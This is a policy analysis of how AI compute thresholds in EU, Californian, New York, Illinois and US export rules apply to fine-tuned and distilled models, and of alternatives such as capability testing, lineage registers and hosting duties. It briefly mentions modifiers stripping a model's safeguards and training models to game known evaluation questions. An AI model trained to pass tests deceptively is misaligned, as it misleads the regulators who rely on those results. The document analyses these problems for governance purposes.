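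The law is less clear when someone fine-tunes another company's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether the modifier has to count the original developer's compute and concludes that the statute "seems to say yes". *More on SB 53*, a commentary written before the governor signed the bill, reaches the opposite conclusion. It relies on the definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, since someone who only fine-tunes a finished model has not used the compute that pretrained it. A reader objected in the comments that the counting rule explicitly includes the original training run.

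The two readings give very different results when the original model is very large. Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a student adds a $9 adapter. If the original compute counts, the student becomes a frontier developer, because the statute sets no minimum size for a modification. If only the student's own compute counts, the student could use almost 20 million times as much compute without becoming a frontier developer.

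Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the modifier adds 2 × 10^25. The total passes California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the modifier is a frontier developer on Curl's reading. On the other reading, neither developer is, because neither used that much compute alone. The EU has the same gap at its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The narrower reading seems to fit California's text better. The counting rule determines whether a model is a frontier model, but the definition of a frontier developer refers separately to what "the person" used. The counting rule also has a clear purpose even apart from outside modifiers, because companies regularly upgrade their own models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the threshold as cumulative, but that leaves open who the developer is.

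The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amends the state's RAISE Act, copies both definitions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same counting rule but a shorter definition of the developer, which covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Because this definition omits the words "the person has used", it is easier to argue in Illinois that the compute used to train the original model counts toward a modifier's total.

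A modifier may also be unable to find out how much compute that was. Curl points out that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for Qwen. The Commission has fallback thresholds for modifiers who can neither find the figure nor estimate it, but the three states do not.

### What the original developer has to consider

Under the state laws, most of the responsibility for modified models probably stays with the original developers, if their models are large enough. "Deploying" a frontier model includes making it available for others to modify, so publishing the weights counts. Large developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include foreseeable risks that deployment will contribute to mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. A developer that publishes its weights would find it hard to justify leaving cheap fine-tuning out of its risk assessment.

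A frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. *More on SB 53* warns that this could make original developers report on changes made by strangers, who may be anonymous. It proposes a sentence to rule that out, but California's lawmakers did not add such a sentence. However, the duty applies when the developer deploys the modified version, and original developers do not normally deploy versions modified by strangers.

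None of the three states specifies how large a modification must be to count as substantial. Large developers must explain in their own published frameworks how they decide this. This gives them more freedom than a numerical limit would, but it does not identify outsiders who modify a model.

New York's amended law also allows a large developer to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm, such as a person who fine-tuned its model. The provision does not require that person to test the model beforehand.

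### The revenue threshold

Even if a modifier counts as a frontier developer, most of the duties apply only if it is a "large frontier developer". All three states define this as a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty in California | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
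|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report, such as intended uses and restrictions | yes | yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | yes | yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | yes | yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | no | yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | no | yes |
| Submit summaries of risks from internal use | no | yes |

California and New York also fine only large developers for breaking these transparency and reporting rules. A student whose adapter made them a frontier developer would have to publish a short report but would not face these fines for failing to. New York exempts academic AI research at its accredited colleges and universities altogether.

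The revenue does not have to come from AI. *More on SB 53* cites a figure of about 9,100 US companies with sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, retailers and hospital systems. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively and might technically qualify if it fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service. That would depend on which Qwen model it used. If Airbnb used the one that s1 was built on, it would be far below the compute threshold, even if it had to count all the compute used to train the original model.

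A revenue test also means that if a small company and a large one make the same dangerous upgrade, only the large one can have the full set of duties. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the Act's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

Curl suggests counting all the compute in a modified model but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. Under this approach, Google could be responsible for a modification, but Airbnb would not be. Curl would have California's Department of Technology make the change, but the Act only allows the department to recommend new definitions to the Legislature. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

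### New York's lost clause on distillation

New York's original RAISE Act would have covered some models that the current state laws miss. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the compute cost more than $5 million. The distilled model did not have to reach 10^26 FLOP itself.

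Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed that clause, along with a requirement that other frontier models cost more than $100 million in compute. The new text contains no substitute. The statute's counting rule does not mention the teacher's compute when a company trains an open-weight model on traces from a much larger teacher. Curl suggests that regulators may need to include that compute, although they would often be unable to find out how much was used.

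The old clause would not have covered cheap upgrades anyway. Even the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 cost far less than $5 million, so the clause would have applied only to companies that distill on a very large scale.

The original Act also counted a developer as large only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup can spend that much of its investors' money before it has significant revenue, so the change to a revenue test could release it from the heavier duties even if it trains the same models.

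### SB 1047's two limits

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with fine-tuning more directly. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned one of these models would have become the developer of a new covered model if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

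At $3 per H100-hour and 50 percent utilisation, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $50 million, so the compute limit would have mattered more than the cost limit. A modifier who spent between $10 million and $50 million would have produced a "covered model derivative". The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the derivative from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

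The bill listed fine-tuned copies as derivatives only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy made with a $9 upgrade would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified once somebody combined it with other software. Even if it did not, the original developer would have had to consider cheap upgrades, because its testing procedure had to cover the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size.

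The bill's fine-tuning limit applied only if the starting model was already covered. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that fine-tuning a smaller model apparently would not have counted toward the threshold. For example, Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 took roughly 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the fine-tuning limit, but the Moonshot model it started from took far less than 10^26.

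One draft of the bill, as quoted in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, would also have required a developer that made fine-tuning possible to give modifiers enough information to work out whether they had crossed the limit. Such a duty would help modifiers under any test that depends on the original model's compute, including the EU's.

### The executive order and the export rule

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the order on whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold. If it didn't, a developer could have avoided reporting by training a model to just below the threshold and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning.

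They proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute, so that small adjustments would not require tracking. Their calculation starts from the smallest improvement they considered statistically reliable, a 2 percent reduction in prediction error. On the pretraining trend they used, this takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up. The result depends heavily on the trend. With the weaker relationship that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the same reduction would take about 50 percent more compute. Both figures also assume that fine-tuning improves a model in the way that more pretraining does, which is a poor assumption for reasoning upgrades.

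The US export rule came closest to the EU's approach. It required a license to send the weights of certain closed models abroad if their training used more than 10^26 operations. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* confirms that this total included fine-tuning. Published weights were exempt. A closed model built from an open-weight one was normally exempt too, unless the additional training was large enough.

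According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the limit for additional training was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. Composer 2.5 would have exceeded the 2.5 × 10^25 figure, but its total compute was too low for the rule to apply. The rule covered only exports, so anyone who modified a model and kept the weights in the United States did not need a license.

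### Relative and fixed limits as models grow

For an original model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, the EU criterion, the export rule and SB 1047 set similar limits. The limits differ more for larger models. The table assumes the original is also the most advanced open-weight model.

| Rule | Modifier's limit if the original took just over 10^26 FLOP | Limit if the original took 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
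| EU one-third criterion | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 |
| 2025 export rule | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| SB 1047 | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| State laws, counting only the modifier's compute | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| State laws, counting the original compute too | none: any modification counts | none: any modification counts |

Upgrading the larger model with 5 percent of its original compute, about the share DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, would take 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That would exceed SB 1047's fixed limit but stay well below both relative limits. A fixed limit can therefore cover a major reasoning upgrade of a very large model, because the same percentage represents more compute as original models grow. It still wouldn't cover an upgrade like s1, which used less than a thousandth of a percent of the original compute. Even for a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train, that share would be less than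 10^22 FLOP, or about $17,000 worth of H100 time.

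## Should the threshold be kept, lowered or replaced?

The one-third criterion is worth keeping for heavy retraining, but changing the number would not make it a good test for cheap upgrades. To cover the $9 Tina run, the limit would have to be about 11,000 times lower, and it could then also cover tens of thousands of harmless models. Testing what a modified model can do would be more accurate, and basic tests cost little. The hard part is deciding which models to test, and who has to act on the results if the modifier is anonymous.

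The table applies the main options to three cases: Tina; a hypothetical outside company that turns DeepSeek-V3 into R1 with about 5 percent of V3's compute; and Composer 2, for which Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot did.

| Option | Covers Tina? | Covers R1? | Covers Composer 2? | Works if the modifier is anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the limit at one third | no | no | yes | no |
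| Lower it to 1% | no | yes | yes | no |
| Lower it to 0.003% | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Test how much the model changed | doubtful | yes | yes | if someone else tests the published weights |
| Test for dangerous abilities | no | if it has them | if it has them | if someone else tests the published weights |
| Regulate large AI companies | no | depends on the company | probably | no |
| Register models and regulate hosting sites | yes | if published | no | partly |
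| Combine a compute limit with a risk review | only if the review finds a major risk | only if the review finds a major risk | yes | no |

### What a compute limit does well

Under a compute limit, a company can find out before it spends any money whether it will have duties. It has to reserve chips for a large training run anyway, so it can estimate the operations from its plans. A clear number also makes the law easier to explain. Three days after the AI Office published its draft in April 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) concluded that the draft's systemic-risk duties did not apply to any company then modifying other people's models.

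*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists further advantages of a compute threshold. Data-centre operators can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its training data. Developers who keep the same design and training method can't easily cut compute without getting a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold applies mainly to organizations that can afford to comply. A Commission spokesperson expressed a similar concern about modifiers, saying that businesses making only a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" (quoted in The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*).

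Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter and base the required safety measures on evaluations. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires systemic-risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a developer may proceed with a risky activity.

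*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker points out that lawmakers never justified 10^25 or 10^26 operations over some other number. Small models also keep overtaking much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion. Better data, instruction training and extra computation at the time of use all improve a model without adding much to its training compute. These objections are now standard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for instance, lists extra computation at the time of use, distillation and fine-tuning as ways around a threshold.

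Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, but they think Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. Much of this disagreement depends on what happens to a developer above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a rule against deploying certain models needs a careful cost-benefit analysis, whereas a duty to register has almost no downside and would give the government much more information about who is building what.

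However, the argument for using compute as a first filter does not extend to the one-third criterion. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used for pretraining, not fine-tuning. They argue that research on how performance grows with compute is about pretraining, and that fine-tuning normally adds little to the total. People also fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. Instead, they would evaluate the original model with fine-tuning applied, and test upgraded versions periodically or when they amount to a new model family.

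A first filter also has to avoid missing the models it is meant to find. Later tests can clear a harmless model that was selected by mistake, but nobody tests a model that the filter missed. The one-third criterion's mistakes are mostly misses. It burdens very few harmless modifiers, but it would have missed R1.

Knowing the operation count in advance also matters less for a cheap upgrade. A company planning a $50 million training run needs to know beforehand which duties it will have. Someone who spends $9 and then learns that duties apply can abandon the upgrade and lose $9. Counting operations therefore has the least advantage for cheap upgrades, where the count is also the poorest guide to capability.

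The criterion works as intended for a run the size of Composer 2. Cursor could have estimated its compute in advance, and the companies that supplied the chips could have confirmed the figure. A company that can pay for that much training can also afford documentation and testing.

### Repairing the count

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds and close the gaps in them. Their proposal to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute would not change the result in any of the three cases. Judging by 2024, it would apply to few others. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest share Heim and Koessler knew of that year was about 14 percent. But Pistillo and Villalobos would also add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, so a chain of modifiers could not multiply a model's compute without anyone reaching the limit.

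They also propose an allowance for distillation. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can reach a given level with as little as a tenth of the compute, so regulators could multiply its compute by up to ten before comparing it with a threshold. This would matter for a company distilling on a very large scale but not for s1, which would only go from under 0.001 percent of the original compute to under 0.01 percent.

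Their allowance for computation at the time of use could have a much larger effect. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer is usually equivalent to using about 100 times more training compute. If the same rate held for small increases, making a model's answers twice as long would be equivalent to multiplying the original training compute by 1.6 to 2. The reasoning upgrade that Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied doubled the length of its model's answers. Under such a rule, it would count as adding 60 to 100 percent to the original compute, well above the one-third threshold.

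This is a big stretch from an estimate based on far larger increases. The rule would also be hard to apply, because a modifier who publishes weights doesn't control how long other people let the model run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that any threshold that includes computation at the time of use would depend on how somebody uses the model as well as on the model itself. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold attaches duties to this kind of computation.

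### How far the limit would have to fall

The table shows the cheapest run that would meet different limits, assuming $3 per H100-hour and 50 percent utilisation.

| Limit, as a share of the original compute | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (current criterion) | $93,000 | $2 million | $21 million |
| 15% | $42,000 | $890,000 | $9.6 million |
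| 1% | $2,800 | $59,000 | $640,000 |
| 0.003% (low enough for Tina) | $8 | $180 | $1,900 |
| 0.0003% (low enough for s1) | under $1 | $18 | $190 |

At the lowest limit, anyone fully fine-tuning a model pretrained on 18 trillion tokens would become a provider after 54 million tokens of training. A shop that trained a chatbot on 110,000 customer-service conversations of 500 tokens each, or 55 million tokens, would meet the limit.

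Setting the threshold at a fixed number of operations would not solve the problem. Tina's training took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20, or 38 times as many. A threshold low enough to cover Tina would also cover anyone who modified a model on a single A100 overnight. It would be strictest for people who modify large models, because training on each token takes more operations. Someone fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would reach it after about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 novels.

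Nobody seems to have published a count of modified models by the compute used to modify them. On 30 December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than a million models on Hugging Face, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. The numbers are almost certainly higher now. Some of these versions would not reach a lower threshold, because modifications such as quantization need almost no training. But even if only one in ten of the Llama versions did, that would be 8,000 new providers from one family of models.

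*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that governments could struggle to supervise that many. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 such models at the end of 2024.

How serious this would be depends on the duties. If 8,000 modifiers each filled in a short online form and the AI Office spent an hour on each form, the work would keep about five officials busy for a year. If each modifier had to assess systemic risks, most would probably stop publishing or ignore the rule. People who want to remove a model's safeguards would have the strongest reason to ignore it, and the AI Office would have no easy way to find them.

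Of the lower limits, about 1 percent seems the easiest to defend. It would cover R1, whichever way its compute is counted, and NVIDIA's upgrade of Llama 3.1 405B. Few hobbyists would reach it unless they were training a very small model. Under Heim and Koessler's principle, this limit could trigger only a notification and a short description of the training, while the heavier duties stayed at one third. The Commission now uses the one-third threshold for everything from a data summary to a full assessment of systemic risk.

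But a 1 percent limit would still miss some of the strongest low-compute upgrades, such as those by Tian and colleagues, which used less than 0.1 percent. The AI Office's draft limit of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP may or may not have covered them, because each training run used roughly that much.

Hooker's alternative is a limit that moves automatically, set at a percentile of the models released each year. This would keep the number of covered models predictable. If regulators ranked modifications by compute, though, Tina and s1 would still be near the bottom. Hooker would instead rank models by an index of several performance measures, which would require someone to test them.

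### Testing how much the model changed

A regulator could drop the proxy and compare the modified model with the original directly. The computation is affordable. If a 32-billion-parameter model answered all 16,000 questions in ADeLe, the collection behind the capability profiles, and wrote 10,000 tokens for each, it would use about 10^19 FLOP, or six H100-hours at 50 percent utilisation. Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text, so a realistic price is between $20 and $100. Testing a model the size of Tina would cost a few dollars.

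So the test could cost more than the upgrade, but not so much more that testing is ruled out. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* concludes that for small fine-tuning recipes like its own, an auditor's main problem is access rather than compute. Anyone can download a published model, so the AI Office, a university or a hosting site could test it without asking the modifier. They could do this even if the modifier is anonymous, but not if the modifier keeps the model private or serves it only through its own product.

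The modifier is the obvious choice to run the test, but it has a reason to want a reassuring result. It could choose the most favorable of several test runs, or train the model to answer known test questions as the original did. An outside tester with unpublished questions would be more reliable.

R1 and Composer 2 would very likely show large changes. Tina might not, and that would arguably be the right result for a small model that got somewhat better at competition problems. The test would give the wrong result for an upgrade that changed a model's values or removed its safeguards, unless it also measured such tendencies.

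### Testing for dangerous abilities

Most upgrades make a model better at something harmless, so a regulator might prefer to test only for abilities that could cause severe harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a particular field at which stricter duties begin. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and cybersecurity is one example. Tina, a mathematics upgrade to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, would almost certainly stay far below such a level. This approach would then exempt it from the stricter duties because of its limited abilities, which is a better reason than its low cost.

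*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that thresholds based on risk evaluation results are promising but have practical problems. It suggests that government institutes in the United States and United Kingdom could offer guidance, and that developers' safety frameworks might help the industry agree on threshold levels.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes models and systems as frontier AI, in need of outside audits, if their general performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. DeepSeek's R1 would very likely have met this definition at its release, and Tina would not have come close. But the most advanced open-weight models are now only months behind the best proprietary ones, so many of them would meet the definition before anyone upgraded them. An audit of the original model that included fine-tuning could then cover many upgrades at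 once.

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities are expensive. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing when they tried to elicit gpt-oss's most dangerous abilities. Doing the same for each of the 80,000 Llama versions would cost $80 billion or more. Giving them all a basic test at $20 to $100 per model would cost between $1.6 million and $8 million. The two kinds of test would have to be combined, with basic tests for many models and thorough ones for the few that score highly or spread widely. The number of users could help select models for the thorough tests. The Joint Research Centre's 2025 collection includes a study of a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

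Government institutes or specialist auditors would have to run the expensive tests, because few modifiers have the expertise. They could test an anonymous modifier's model as easily as any other published model. But if the model proved dangerous, nobody would be available to carry out the modifier's duties, and the authority could only ask websites to remove it.

### Rules for companies

Regulating companies instead of individual models avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Lawmakers would choose companies by their revenue or spending and require each to manage the risks of every model it trains. This suits a company like Cursor, which updates its Composer model several times a day. It could also cover a company that trains a powerful teacher model, keeps it private and uses it to upgrade an open-weight model. Each regulated company would pay for testing, perhaps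 with an outside auditor, and could spread the cost over many models.

The main difficulty is deciding which companies to cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that company-level limits can bring in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, and the American state laws show the same problem. A limit based on spending on AI development would be more precise, but an authority would have to check companies' accounts to see which expenses were for AI.

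Rules that apply only to companies above a threshold would also leave out small companies that do important work cheaply. A startup could pay for the training that turned V3 into R1 without reaching any plausible company threshold. The rules would not cover Tina's developers or an anonymous modifier either. They could therefore replace the one-third criterion for heavy retraining, but they would add little for cheap upgrades.

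### Registers and hosting sites

A register of model lineage would record which model each modified version came from, who trained it and on what data. It would help people find related versions when one had a problem, though it would not measure capability. If an authority discovered that a particular set of reasoning traces made models dangerous, it could search the register for every model trained on them. It could also add up the compute used along a chain of modifications.

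The main cost would be the uploader's time, perhaps a few minutes per model. A false entry would sometimes be easy to detect. If a modifier has merged a LoRA adapter into a model, a hosting site with a copy of the original can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix the result is

W′ − W = BA

which, apart from rounding errors, has a rank no higher than the adapter's. For Tina that rank is 32, far lower than a random difference between two large matrices would have. The subtraction would identify both the original model and the method. Full fine-tuning leaves a less distinctive pattern, but small changes to every matrix would still make the original easy to recognize.

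Hacker and Holweg propose two voluntary registers in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. One would store reference copies of original models and the other would record the main features of modified ones. The Act's existing database covers only high-risk systems and contains descriptions, not models. They argue that storing weights is feasible because even very large models take up terabytes at most, but that training datasets would be too large and sensitive to store. To encourage providers to take part, they would change liability law so that if a provider had not registered a reference copy, courts would presume the original model was at fault until the provider showed otherwise. This would need new legislation. A register of original models is less necessary for open-weight models, which are already public, but someone still has to preserve the exact version.

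Hacker and Holweg would also give hosting services duties like those of online platforms under the Digital Services Act, such as moderating content, publishing transparency reports and letting people flag harmful models. A hosting service could go further and require a basic test once a model passed a certain number of downloads. Only widely used models would then need testing, and the service already has the download figures.

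Hosting duties are the most practical way to deal with models from anonymous modifiers, because a site can remove a file without knowing who uploaded it. They don't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and a determined modifier can move to another site or share the file directly. They also wouldn't cover Composer 2, because Cursor offers it through its own coding assistant. Hosting duties therefore fit fairly well with a high compute limit, which covers companies that are easy to identify.

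### A shared scheme for modified models

Hacker and Holweg's larger proposal is to divide compliance work between original providers and modifiers. They reject requiring every modifier to prove that a model's risks have not changed, because that would overwhelm small companies. They also reject exempting all small modifications, because that would ignore evidence that a little fine-tuning can cause broad and unexpected misbehavior.

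They would therefore add a second test, which they call consequence scanning, to the one-third criterion. The modifier would consider whom the change could affect and what could go wrong. The test builds on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. A modifier would become responsible if it used more than a third of the original compute or if the scan found a major risk, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary.

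The consequences would be less drastic than they are now, when a modifier has either a provider's duties or none:

| | Substantial modification | Minor modification |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Risk evaluation in proportion to the change | Internal review of possible consequences |
| Records | Documentation | Documentation |
| If harm occurs | Product liability and tort law | Mainly tort law |

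Small companies could use templates and established codes of conduct, but their size would not reduce their liability.

The original provider would run standard tests on its own model, and the modifier would repeat them on the modified version and add tests for its intended use. Comparing the two sets of results would help show who caused a problem. For example, if an insurance chatbot discriminates against certain customers, the original provider would be responsible if the original model does too, and the modifier would be responsible if only the modified version does.

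This comparison can mislead if the fault is rare in the original model. A harmful answer that the original model gives 1 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of not appearing in 100 test answers (0.99^100). If fine-tuning then made the answer common, testers would blame only the modifier, although the original model already had the tendency. Testers would have to collect many answers to each question, as researchers do when they look for hidden abilities.

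The scheme would treat Composer 2 as a substantial modification because of its compute. Tina would almost certainly count as a minor one, since a review seems unlikely to find a major risk. R1's classification would depend on the review. A careful company would probably notice that much better reasoning could also help people with harmful projects, but a company hoping to avoid duties might conclude that it had only improved the model's mathematics.

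It is less clear how s1 would be classified. Hacker and Holweg classify light fine-tuning as generally minor but say distillation creates an entirely new model, partly because they associate it with a large training run. Training s1 on a stronger model's answers took 26 minutes. If that counted as distillation, a student who spent about $20 could take on a provider's full duties.

The scheme's weakest point is that a minor modification needs only a review on paper. Hacker and Holweg rightly argue that small amounts of fine-tuning can have effects nobody expects, and reviewers working on paper can find only the effects they think of. Adding the basic comparison test would fix much of this for less than $100 in computing. That would help with careless modifiers but not with anonymous or hostile ones, who would skip both the review and the test.

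Hacker and Holweg also support the AI Office's draft rule on combined compute above 10^25 FLOP, which the Commission left out of its final guidelines. Restoring the rule would be a simple way to close a gap without affecting anyone who makes a cheap upgrade.

An earlier proposal was for the Commission to settle the status of modified models in a binding act, perhaps with a mandate from the planned amendments to the AI Act. Those amendments, made in July 2026, left the rules for modifiers unchanged, so changing the guidelines is now the quicker route. The Commission could add a capability test or a lower limit for notification to the guidelines, but it cannot use them to create new duties for modifiers who are not providers.

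### Regulating uses and preparing for misuse

All of these options assume that someone can find the modifier or the modified model. A person who downloads open weights and trains an adapter at home may leave no trace. Checks on rented computing would not help either. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that California's SB 1047 would have made data centres identify only customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, or more than 10^26 operations. Turning V3 into R1 took less than a three-hundredth of that.

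Even if governments cannot control cheap upgrades at their source, they can still control many of their uses. The AI Act's rules for hiring software apply however much the developer spent on fine-tuning. Fraud is illegal whichever model the fraudster used. Hacker and Holweg would extend criminal law to anyone in the chain who violates fundamental duties and whose system others use for serious crimes, such as producing abusive images. Authorities that pursue harmful uses also don't have to decide which of 80,000 models to inspect.

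Governments can also make misuse less damaging. Heim and Koessler point out that the risk from a model depends on its abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Fixing software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the harm from an upgraded model that no regulator knew existed. These measures would work equally well against a model that somebody stole or trained from scratch.

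The strongest objection is that such protection takes years to build and has to work everywhere, while an attacker needs only one gap. Hospitals and small towns often run old software that they cannot replace quickly. Punishing misuse afterwards is also a poor substitute for preventing a large attack. This is a reason to keep some duties on original developers, as Williams and colleagues recommend.

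The argument for resilience is also much stronger for Tina than for Composer 2. Nobody can stop people from making $9 upgrades, and most of those upgrades need no oversight. But a company that trains for months on chips in three regions is easy to find, can afford to test its model and can be ordered to fix it. If regulators gave up on control at the source because they can't reach small modifiers, they would also exempt the few large ones they can supervise.
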